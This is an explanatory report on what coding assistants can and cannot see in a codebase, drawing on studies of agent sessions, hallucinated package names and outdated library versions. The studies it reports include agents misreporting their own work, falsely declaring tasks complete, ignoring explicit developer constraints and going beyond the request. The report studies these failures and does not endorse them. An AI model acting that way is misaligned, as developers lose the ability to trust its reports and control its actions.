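# How coding assistants should handle what they cannot see in a codebase

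## What a coding assistant can and cannot see

A coding assistant is an AI system that helps people write or change software. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Some coding assistants complete the line a programmer is typing, and others answer questions in a chat. Coding agents are assistants that open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. In this report, the developer is the person who gives the assistant its task.

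Coding assistants see only part of the software they work on. A project may have thousands of files, and some important facts about it aren't in any of them, such as what the production server actually runs or what the team agreed in conversation. When an assistant lacks a fact that its work depends on, it often proceeds on an assumption, which is something it relies on as true in its answer or action but has neither checked nor been told. Many assumptions turn out to be right, but code based on a wrong one can look just as finished as code based on a right one.

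### What a software project consists of

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Most teams also rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people publish in numbered versions. A new version may rename or remove a function, so code that works with version 1 can fail with version 2. Many projects therefore have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library the project uses. npm, the installation tool for JavaScript libraries, writes one automatically whenever it changes a project's installed libraries. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, this lets teammates and servers install exactly the same versions.

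Code runs in an environment, which consists of the machine, installed software, settings, data and permissions. The code in one repository usually runs in several environments, including each developer's laptop, a test server, and production, which real customers use. These environments can differ in ways that no file in the repository shows.

Teams also have conventions, which are rules or habits about how they write, test and document changes. Some are written down, and others show only in the existing code. Teams can tell a coding agent about their conventions in an instruction file, a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format for these files. Its sample file gives the commands that install and test a project and the format for pull request titles. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's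 maintainers review before accepting it. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists a reviewable history of what changed and why as one benefit, so old pull requests are a good place to look for the reasons behind odd-looking code.

### What reaches the model

Suppose an online shop has a page where staff look through customers' orders, and a developer asks a coding assistant to "add CSV export to the orders page". CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text table format that spreadsheet programs can open. The model receives this seven-word request, and what else it receives depends on the kind of assistant.

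A line-completing assistant works mainly from the text near the cursor. According to GitLab's *Code Suggestions contextual awareness*, one such tool always receives the current file's name and its content before and after the cursor. By default it also receives the files open in other tabs, with priority for the most recent ones. It receives files imported by the current file only for JavaScript and TypeScript, and only if the developer turns that on. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions describes a similar prompt for Copilot, made from the code around the cursor and contextual information such as snippets from open tabs, and warns that the suggestions may miss larger design or architectural issues. In the shop, a developer who starts typing an export function will get a plausible body for it, but the shop may end up with a duplicate if a working export helper already exists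 in another folder and isn't open in a tab.

A chat assistant gets what the developer types or pastes, plus some context that the surrounding program adds. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot Chat in a code editor adds context such as the repository's name, the developer's open files and the earlier conversation. In Windows Terminal, it adds only the name of the command shell and the chat history. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the developer thinks to paste. If a developer pastes the code for an orders page but forgets a customer export written last year, the answer will fit only the orders page.

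A coding agent can fetch text itself, but its model never accesses files directly. The model specifies a step, and a program called the harness carries it out and returns the output. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides from August 2026, follows one such step. The model outputs the test command, the harness checks that its policy allows the command, the operating system runs the tests, and the line "2 failed, 14 passed" is added to the model's context. The model then selects the next step. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also includes memory and permission boundaries in the harness, so whoever builds the harness determines much of what the model can see.

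Given the CSV request, an agent might search the repository for the word "export", open the matching files, read the lockfile and run the tests before writing any code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the company's agent can reach on a developer's machine: the project's files, any command the developer could run, the recent history of changes and the instruction file. Claude can therefore open any part of the project, which is a more exact description than Anthropic's conclusion that it "sees your whole project". The agent still has to choose what to open, and the right choice changes as the work goes on. *The Missing Complement* (2026) tested this choice at 500 points captured from coding agents' runs in 45 repositories. A search limited to five pieces of code returned everything necessary 78.7% of the time when the agent's next decision had a single requirement, and 36.2%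 of the time when it had three or more.

Agents that run on a vendor's servers see less of the developer's surroundings. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in an isolated container. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the container can use the network while it installs libraries but then goes offline by default, and the system removes any passwords and keys before the agent starts work. Such an agent can run the shop's tests, but it cannot normally query the live database. Copilot's cloud agent gets its own temporary environment, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* notes that by default it can access only the repository named in the task. If the shop keeps its permission rules in a second repository, that agent will not find them until somebody changes the settings.

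### The context window and the training cutoff

A model reads only what is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. For a coding agent, the window holds the conversation so far, the contents of opened files, the output of commands and the instruction file. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for every current model. A long session can still fill the window. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A new session starts without the old conversation, which is one reason to keep lasting rules in an instruction file.

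A coding assistant must rely on what it remembers from training for anything missing from its context window. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources by inventing four libraries that no model could have seen in training. They asked models to convert code from version 1 of each library to version 2, and a program checked 12 requirements per task. In 154 trials, models received the task description but no files or tools, and they met none of the requirements. When the prompt included the change log and the source files, models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials and all 12 in 213.

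The researchers say this result is to be expected. Their test with Pydantic, a real Python library for checking data, is more informative. With no files to read, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests, evidently from memory. The researchers then renamed the library's functions and settings but kept their behaviour the same. After this change, 66 of 70 trials passed only the same 24 tests. Those 66 trials came from seven model families, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Relying on memory worked fairly well for a popular public library, but much worse once the names differed from the public ones. A company's private code is closer to the invented libraries, since a model has most likely never seen it.

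A fact's position in the context window made no visible difference. When Mohammadi and colleagues placed a fact 128,000 characters away from the edit, it worked as well as one right beside it. But none of their runs lasted long enough to push a fact out of the window, so they do not test the losses Anthropic warns about.

A model's memory is also limited by its training cutoff, the point after which its training data stops. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that a model may know nothing of what came later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for it. If a new version of a CSV library came out in August, neither model will know about it unless a tool brings the documentation or source code into the context window. Old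 projects have the reverse problem. If a project's lockfile names a library version from 2022, that version may lack functions that the model remembers well.

### Nine facts behind one request

To add the export properly, an assistant needs to know at least the following. A changelog, in the third row, is a file where a project lists its changes for its users.

| What the assistant must know | Where the answer is | Group |
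|---|---|---|
| Where the shop's other exports live | The source files | Found by reading files |
| Which CSV library the project uses | The lockfile | Found by reading files |
| Whether a changelog entry is due | The contribution guide, or recent pull requests | Found by reading files |
| Whether the installed library matches the lockfile | A command that lists installed versions | Found by running something |
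| How long an export of 200,000 orders takes | A trial run | Found by running something |
| Who may export customers' details | The manager responsible for that data | Known only to people |
| Which date format the accountants' software accepts | The accountants | Known only to people |
| Whether the file should hold all orders or only those filtered on screen | Nowhere yet | Not yet decided by anyone |
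| How many rows one export may have | Nowhere yet | Not yet decided by anyone |

The sorting matters because each group calls for a different response: opening a file, running a command, asking someone who knows, or asking someone entitled to decide. Whether that response is worthwhile in a given case depends partly on the effort and risk involved.

A coding assistant can learn even what a program is supposed to do by reading. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asks agents to find and fix bugs without any description of the fault, so every bug was checked to make sure an agent could tell right behaviour from wrong. Usually the evidence was a user-visible statement in the repository. Otherwise it was mostly different code in the same repository, or a definition elsewhere that the repository pointed to. Only two bugs rested solely on failures that are wrong in any program, such as a crash or an endless loop.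 The benchmark deliberately excludes bugs whose correct behaviour could not be determined in these ways, so it does not measure how common they are in ordinary work.

Some facts about code can be learned only by running it. An agent can't establish how an export will handle 200,000 orders by rereading its own code and finding it convincing. In an experiment described in slides from UT Austin, the software company LangChain kept the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and changed only the harness. The original agent tended to write a solution, read it over and stop. The new harness made it run a check before finishing, among other changes, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The compulsory check contributed more than any other single change. However, a run directly tests only the environment where it takes place, so a quick export from a test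 database of fifty orders is weak evidence about production.

Local knowledge is what the developer knows about the project, its users and its history that the assistant cannot read anywhere. It may include the accountants' date format if the developer has dealt with them before; otherwise the developer will have to ask them. Developers often leave such knowledge out without meaning to. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), staff member Thariq Shihipar describes "unknown knowns", things so obvious to him that he would never write them down, though he would recognise them on sight. A direct question may not bring these out, because the developer does not think of them as information. Shihipar instead has the model build a rough prototype early and reacts to it.

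No one at the shop has ever thought about the row limit, so asking what it is will get no useful answer, and a developer pressed for a number may make one up. Somebody has to decide, and an assistant can help by laying out the options with their consequences. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a change to the instructions for OpenAI's Codex, makes a coarser distinction. It separates discoverable facts, which the agent should look for before asking, from preferences and tradeoffs, which it should raise early with two to four options and a recommended default. That distinction is sound, but the finer division is worth keeping because running a command can change things in a way that reading a file does not, and because reporting the accountants' date format is different from choosing a row limit.

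A fact can move from one group to another. If the customer export already checks that the person clicking is a manager, reading that code may be enough to suggest who should have access to the orders. Once the team settles on a row limit and writes it into AGENTS.md, every later agent can read it. The grouping also depends on the assistant. For a chat assistant without tools, the version of the CSV library is in the same group as the accountants' preferences until the developer pastes in the relevant line of the lockfile.

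## How often assistants act on wrong assumptions, and why

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that he had gone from about 80% manual coding to about 80% agent coding within a few weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he called the change a "net huge improvement" but still advised watching the models closely. The blog post *There is no skill in AI coding* quotes his list of their mistakes. He wrote that the most common is making wrong assumptions on the developer's behalf and that models "just run along with them without checking". He added that they don't ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies.

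In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes how such a mistake spreads. The model misunderstands something early and builds a whole feature on it, and the developer doesn't notice until five pull requests later. Osmani and Karpathy were both writing from their own experience. Since then, several research groups have counted mistakes across many developers and agents, and their results support only part of Karpathy's description.

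### What developers corrected in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), studied 20,574 sessions logged between September 2024 and April 2026 from 1,639 repositories. The developers used Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and a few other agents. Most of the logs do not record which model was running.

The researchers counted episodes of "misalignment", meaning visible breakdowns between developer and agent that the developer had to correct or object to. In AI safety, the word usually concerns a system's goals. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes with supporting quotations. A second pass discarded those the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The 16,118 episodes average about four for every five sessions, though some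 sessions had several and many had none.

GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong in each episode. An episode could have several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
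| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

When an agent misreads a developer's intent, it has usually made a wrong assumption about what the developer wants. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In 44.10% of episodes of misread intent, the request had left out something important.

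A wrong project diagnosis is a false assumption about the software. In one session, a developer pasted build errors that named files. The agent replied that those files did not exist and blamed outdated settings, but the next build gave the same errors. Acting before gathering enough information about the project accounted for 41.01% of wrong diagnoses.

Failures counted under other labels can also involve wrong assumptions. One agent wrote a test that expected a date function to return 1961, but the function returned 1936. This counts as faulty code, although reading the function would have shown the agent what it returned. Another agent declared all ten parts of a task complete, and the developer immediately hit an error caused by a missing database column. This counts as misreporting, but the agent had also assumed that its work was sound.

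Wrong assumptions, counted as misread intent and wrong diagnosis together, appear in at most 38.5% of episodes, about as many as constraint violations alone. The labels for causes give less support to Karpathy's ranking of wrong assumptions as the most common mistake. Underspecified instructions account for 15.36% of episodes and premature action for 11.11%. The largest cause, at 36.49%, is failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Such an agent already has the information it needs, so searching more files or asking more questions would not help.

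The ranking of causes is shaky, however. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause in 26.85% of all episodes and in about half of those involving faulty code or misreported work, probably because the explanation often lay in files or test results missing from the log. Some of these unexplained episodes may well have begun with a wrong assumption. When GPT-5.4 named a cause, it matched the experts' agreed answer in 72% of a test sample, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%.

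Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, ran automatic classifiers over nearly 43,000 agent runs by Meta's own engineers and detected misbehaviour in about 29%. Failure to follow instructions was again the most common kind, at 15.95% of runs. But this category includes answers that only loosely fit the request, so the figure doesn't show whether agents more often ignored instructions or misunderstood them.

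### Costs, settings and trends

Tang and colleagues found that 90.50% of the breakdowns only took extra effort from developers, such as explaining the request again, or reduced their trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The labels for these effects are the least accurate in the study, matching the experts' answers 64% of the time.

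The limited harm also depended on having a developer there to object, which an agent working overnight would not have had. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99%.

Developers objected more often in editors (0.132 episodes per message) than on the command line (0.051). Underspecified instructions were also a more common cause in editors (17.65% against 11.15%). On the command line, almost half of the episodes involved a violated constraint. Damaging episodes there were more likely than those in editors to affect the wider project (31.03% against 12.70%) or outside systems (7.82% against 1.60%). The two groups used different agents for different work, so the interface may not explain these differences.

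Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate fell by roughly eight episodes per thousand developer messages each month. Wrong diagnoses, faulty code and overreach made up a shrinking share of episodes, while violated constraints and misreported work made up a growing share. Because the overall rate was falling, those last two did not necessarily become more common.

The share of misread intent fell overall but showed no significant trend within editor sessions or within command-line sessions. The overall fall probably reflects the growing number of command-line sessions, where misread intent is less common. On this evidence, agents have become better at diagnosing projects, but misreading the developer may not have become a smaller part of the problem.

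All these figures are based on what was said in the conversation, so they leave out wrong lines that developers fixed by hand without saying so and wrong assumptions that nobody noticed. The sessions also come from people who chose to publish their logs, so early adopters and public projects are over-represented.

### How often developers interrupt and push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for friction. Its collection of real sessions came out in April 2026 and by September held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one developer message and the agent's response. They pushed back after the agent had finished in another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

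Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of the same collection, but found only about one episode per twenty developer messages on the command line. The gap comes largely from what each group counted. Baumann and colleagues counted every message that pushed back, including those from developers who had changed their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"). Tang and colleagues grouped repeated complaints about one problem into a single episode and discarded doubtful cases. The automatic labels in SWE-chat are also rough, since the model that assigned them correctly distinguished pushback from ordinary messages in only 79% of test cases.

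Much of the pushback in SWE-chat is ordinary steering, so the dataset does not show that agents err in half of all turns. A language model also rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. That share may be too high, because the collection misses sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely.

### Agents do check, but their checks miss things

Karpathy's phrase "without checking" is too strong for many agents. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that after agents had written code changes that solved the task, they spent 48–63% of their remaining steps running tests, writing checks and building the program. But an agent's checks can rest on the same misunderstanding as its code. If an agent wrongly believes that the accountants want American dates, it will probably write a test for American dates, and the test will pass.

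Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, measured wrong beliefs more directly. They split the written reasoning from 400 runs by four open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families into separate claims about the task. An average run contained 191 claims that could be checked against the code, the task description or library documentation, and at least 9.6% of these were false. Most of the false claims misdescribed how existing code behaved, and few referred to code that didn't exist. In one run, the model wrote that the program already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two, and the resulting patch was wrong.

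False claims were often harmless, because the agent later corrected itself or nothing in the patch depended on them. They appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs. But the researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to at least one false claim. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the false beliefs caused the defects. It is weaker evidence that correcting them one at a time would solve many more tasks, since most of the patches had other faults and only about one in nine corrections led to a solved task.

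Unnoticed errors also affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents, with models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from 140 Python projects. Each request in a chain built on the code left by the previous one. Agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of whole chains.

Repetition alone would produce a contrast about that large. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of twenty requests has about a 36% chance of completing them all without a failure, and the agents did so in 39% of chains (the 51% includes chains that they repaired along the way). But a request failed about twice as often when it started from code with an undetected mistake. With Claude Opus 5.5, the success rate fell from 96.5% on sound code to 78.1% when three or more earlier requests had failed.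 Osmani's account of mistakes spreading through a project therefore holds for recent models too.

The agents in this experiment declared a request done once their own tests passed. When they judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A short external message that verification had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%.

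### Benchmarks with complete instructions

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 5.5% of claims about the task's requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of claims about existing code. Real developers, however, complained about misread intent more than twice as often as about wrong diagnoses. One likely reason for the difference is that the experiment used a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and benchmark tasks come with fuller instructions than developers usually write.

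*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real opening requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 task descriptions from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem or the feature wanted, with at most a few extras such as a link or a date, versus 7% of the benchmark tasks.

The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. Success rates fell for all seven models they tested, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, dropped from 53.9% to 45.9%. In bug reports, stating the correct behaviour improved success rates by about 8 points, but steps for reproducing the bug and details of the environment didn't measurably help.

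This shows that benchmarks overstate how well agents handle ordinary requests. Kim and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks also taught agents to guess. That is plausible, because companies build models to score well, and a benchmark with complete instructions and nobody to answer questions gives no credit for noticing a gap. The average drop is fairly modest, so the models must often have worked out the missing information or managed without it.

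### Rewards for passing tests

Companies also train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program runs tests on each result, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), people in the field widely regard passing tests as the most reliable reward for this kind of task. But when a wrong solution happens to pass, training reinforces that solution too.

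A lucky guess can earn the same reward as a careful answer. Suppose the hidden test for the shop's export requires dates in the form 2026-12-05. In one attempt, the assistant finds that format in an older export, and in another it guesses. Both attempts pass. Over thousands of attempts, checked answers will pass more often than guesses, so the reward favours checking when the answer is in the repository. But the assistant gets no credit for leaving a question open when the answer is not there.

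If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Declining to answer scores 0, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead carries a penalty of λ, a guess scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

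*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with such a penalty, learned to decline some logic puzzles and answer others. This is direct evidence that the reward can change how readily a model guesses, but the puzzles involved no code to inspect and no developer to ask.

The evidence for coding agents is less direct. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs by eight models that had passed their tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working patch through blind retries, missing checks or similarly disordered work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Training datasets built from example runs commonly keep every run that passed, so these runs count the same as careful ones. However, the label describes a messy process and does not establish that the agent guessed a missing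 fact.

Faulty tests add another element of luck. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a widely used set of training tasks. Language models used as judges flagged 55% of the tasks they assessed as having a test that rejects correct fixes. An attempt at such a task may earn its reward by happening to match a detail that the tests check but a correct fix doesn't need. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks. The gain shows that better tests produce more capable models, but not that those models guess less.

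*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that agents may falsely report success because code gives immediate feedback when it crashes, so training teaches them to treat a program that runs as a finished task. The agents in the study operated business software and almost always reported success, whether or not they had done the job properly. One assumed, with no support in the system, that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge, and wrote working code based on that assumption.

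Trends in real sessions fit this explanation. Faulty code, which tests can catch, has shrunk as a share of breakdowns, while ignored constraints and false reports of success have grown. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may be one reason, but the agents, the developers and the kinds of work all changed over the same period.

### Habits learned from common code

Popular libraries and standard setups appear far more often in a model's training data than any one team's way of working. When a project departs from them, the model may still default to the familiar version. For example, one agent joined two commands with "&&", which is normal in the Bash shell, but the developer's version of PowerShell rejected it.

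The best evidence for this explanation is Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment with a renamed Pydantic library. Models without access to the files did much worse when the names differed from the public ones. The experiment shows that knowledge of common code can mislead a model, but not how often this happens to an agent that can open the files. The session logs provide only partial evidence of the frequency. Tang and colleagues attributed 2.44% of episodes to defaults that overrode a developer's explicit preference, which excludes every case where the developer had not stated one.

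## Checking files, symbols, packages and library versions

Almost every command a coding agent runs depends on facts about the project. For example, `python reproduce.py` works only if the current folder contains `reproduce.py`. An agent that can list files can check this before running the command, and a harness can check it automatically.

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define such checks formally. Let *a* be an action that the agent proposes, and let *s* be the state of the project and its environment just before that action, including the files, the current folder and the installed libraries. The action assumes a set of predicates, φ(*a*). A predicate is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the file `reproduce.py` exists". A lookup, ψ(*p*, *s*), returns whether predicate *p* is true in state *s*. The false predicates make up the set

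H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false }

If this set contains even one predicate, the action is ungrounded in state *s*. The researchers call it a hallucinated tool call.

In one example, an agent tried to import `textual.src`, which assumed that Python could find `src` inside a package called `textual`. In the repository, the package was actually in the folder `src/textual`. The assumed predicate was false, so H(*a*, *s*) was not empty and the import could not work.

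The result depends on the state as well as the action. `python reproduce.py` may be ungrounded until the agent has written the file. An action can also be wrong even when H(*a*, *s*) is empty. If an agent edits the shop's customer export when it should have edited the orders page, both files exist and every predicate about them is true.

### How often agents get files and names wrong

Shan and colleagues measured how common ungrounded actions are using a public collection of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a harness in which models fix problems in Python repositories. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per problem, leaving 4,398 runs with 120,801 actions. Automatic rules flagged likely errors, and two researchers checked each one against the state of the project at that moment. They confirmed 9,595 ungrounded actions, about 8% of all actions. At least one occurred in 43.9% of runs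 (46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones).

Of these actions, 43.3% were based on wrong assumptions about files and folders. Another 41.9% involved Python modules and symbols (names defined in code, such as functions and classes). Most of the rest misused the harness's tools. For example, one agent gave a search command two line numbers instead of a file name.

In 1,120 episodes, the agent eventually ran the intended command successfully, and recovery took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 486 episodes (30.3%), the agent never ran it successfully, and the run failed after a median of 18 more steps. The wrong assumption may not have caused these failures, since an agent that is already struggling with the task will probably also guess more file names.

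The collection dates from 2024, so these rates are for old models. In a newer set of 475 runs with Qwen3.8-27B, an automatic checker found an ungrounded action worth blocking in 79 (16.6%). The problem has probably become less common, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the checker misses some cases and the tasks were different.

### What an automatic check can catch

StateMirror itself reads the proposed command or script, works out the predicates and checks each one without running the action. For the line `from dvc import DVC`, it checks that the package `dvc` exists and then that it contains the symbol `DVC`. In this case the package existed but the symbol did not, so checking only the package would have missed the error. When StateMirror cannot tell whether a predicate holds, it lets the action go ahead.

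The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from four agent systems, of which 1,401 were ungrounded. It flagged 1,075 actions and was right about 1,011 (94.0% precision), finding 72.2% of the ungrounded actions (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), was 0.817. Three language models judged the same actions from a summary of the repository, and the best of them scored 0.604. That model took a median of 17.7 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. These results favor using a program to check whether a file exists over having a model estimate it.

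More than half of the actions in this test were ungrounded, which makes high precision easier to reach than in ordinary work. But precision was also high in a live trial, where 46 of StateMirror's 50 warnings over 3,829 actions preceded a real failure. Its recall is weaker, falling to 53.2% on ungrounded actions from successful runs, partly because some errors depend on objects and files that exist only while a program is running.

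The researchers then replayed each of the 79 affected Qwen3.8 runs up to the ungrounded action. This time StateMirror blocked the action and reported to the agent which predicate was false. Average running time fell by 15.8%, steps by 6.0% and tokens by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without blocking. On this evidence, the check saves time and tokens but doesn't help agents solve more tasks, presumably because they usually recover after an error message anyway.

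An agent whose harness has no such checker can get much of the benefit by listing a folder before naming a path in it and searching for a function's definition before calling the function.

### Package names that do not exist

An agent has to install any library that isn't already on the machine, and the name in the install command determines whose code will run. Python packages come mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from npm's registry. A hallucinated package is a library name that a model gives when the public registry has no library by that name.

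Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and extracted the package names from their answers. In November, the fourth version of the study checked the suspect names against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name registered after the model's answer still counted as hallucinated.

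| Model | Hallucinated share of all package mentions | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The questions came from an earlier study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as the commercial models. Commercial models show little sign of improvement. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used Spracklen's lists of package names, and with those lists the 2026 models' rates ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%.

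The largest single correction in the fourth version removed names that Churilov had originally counted as hallucinations, although the import statements were correct. In Python, the name that a developer installs can differ from the name that code imports, as it did in these cases. For example, `import PIL` needs the package `pillow`, and `import sklearn` needs `scikit-learn`. The names can differ because the registry's name belongs to the whole download, whereas the import name comes from the files inside it. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* treats these as two separate meanings of the word "package".

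If a program fails because there is no module named `PIL`, an agent should not assume that the package to install is also called `PIL`. Python's `packages_distributions()` function lists which installed package provides each import name, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook explains in *What's the difference between a distribution package and an import package?* If the library isn't installed, its own installation instructions are the best source.

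Slopsquatting is an attack in which someone registers a malicious package under a name that models tend to hallucinate. Anyone who installs the package on a model's suggestion runs the attacker's code.

All five models produced the same 104 hallucinated names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders cannot register some of these names, such as the four in a part of npm's registry that belongs to an organisation. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the study's 2,282 hallucinated names, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some people register such names to protect them from misuse. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

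### From one mention to a whole project

A project may need many packages, and the chance that a model hallucinates at least one rises with the number it names. If a model names ten packages, each with an independent 4.09% chance of being hallucinated (the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6), the chance of at least one hallucinated package is 1 − 0.9591¹⁰, or about 34%.

However, the errors probably aren't independent. An unusual task may lead a model to hallucinate several names at once, and an answer often mentions the same package twice, in the install command and again in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,407 hallucinated mentions fell in only about 1,100 answers. If errors cluster like this, the chance of at least one error in ten mentions is lower than 34%, but an affected answer contains more of them. The rate also varies with the request. By the same formula, the chance would be 41% for ten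 Python mentions and about 15% for ten JavaScript mentions. It would probably be much lower than either for ten very well-known libraries.

An agent that can query the registry can look up each package name before installing anything. If the registry has no entry, the agent has caught the error with very little effort. Churilov left such agents out of the study, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often an agent installs the wrong package.

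If the registry has an entry, the agent still has to check that it is the right package, because a slopsquatted package would have an entry too. It can check whether the library's official documentation gives that exact name and when the package first appeared. A two-week-old package that supposedly provides a ten-year-old library is suspicious. Often the agent doesn't need a new package at all. For example, if the shop's lockfile already lists a CSV library, the export can use that one.

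### Why models write for the wrong version

A model can name the right library and still call a function that doesn't exist in the project's version. Models write outdated calls partly because their training data stops at a cutoff date, and partly because older versions have had years to accumulate tutorials, answers and example code. A version released shortly before the cutoff may therefore be rare in the training data.

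*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) found that models favour older versions. The study gave ten models 1,000 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside every library they imported. Depending on the model, they did so for 27% to 95% of imports. The median version each model chose was 9 to 31 months older than that model's training cutoff. The choices also varied little. For Requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version labels were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases.

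The two ends of the 9–31 month range are uncertain because they come from models with no published cutoff. The researchers asked those models for their cutoff dates, which models don't report reliably. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, lagged by about 16 months. Three quarters of the questions were from 2020 to 2022, which may also have biased the models towards versions from that period.

Old versions often failed to install. When the researchers gave the same instruction for 724 test tasks under Python 3.12, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20%, mostly because the code failed before it could run. One cause was that Python 3.12 had dropped `distutils`, a component many older packages need to install. A version that works in one environment can fail in another. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices, the libraries installed and a type checker found no errors in 92% of tasks under Python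 3.10, but only 41% under Python 3.12.

When the researchers put suitable version numbers in the prompt, the pass rates of those nine models rose by 24 to 39 points. GPT-5.4, whose pass rate was already 49%, dropped two points. Supplying versions also cut the share of answers that used a library with a known security flaw from 37–56% to 11–28%. Simply telling the models to avoid such versions changed that share by less than five points in either direction. This is a good reason for an agent to read version numbers from the project rather than rely on general advice to be careful.

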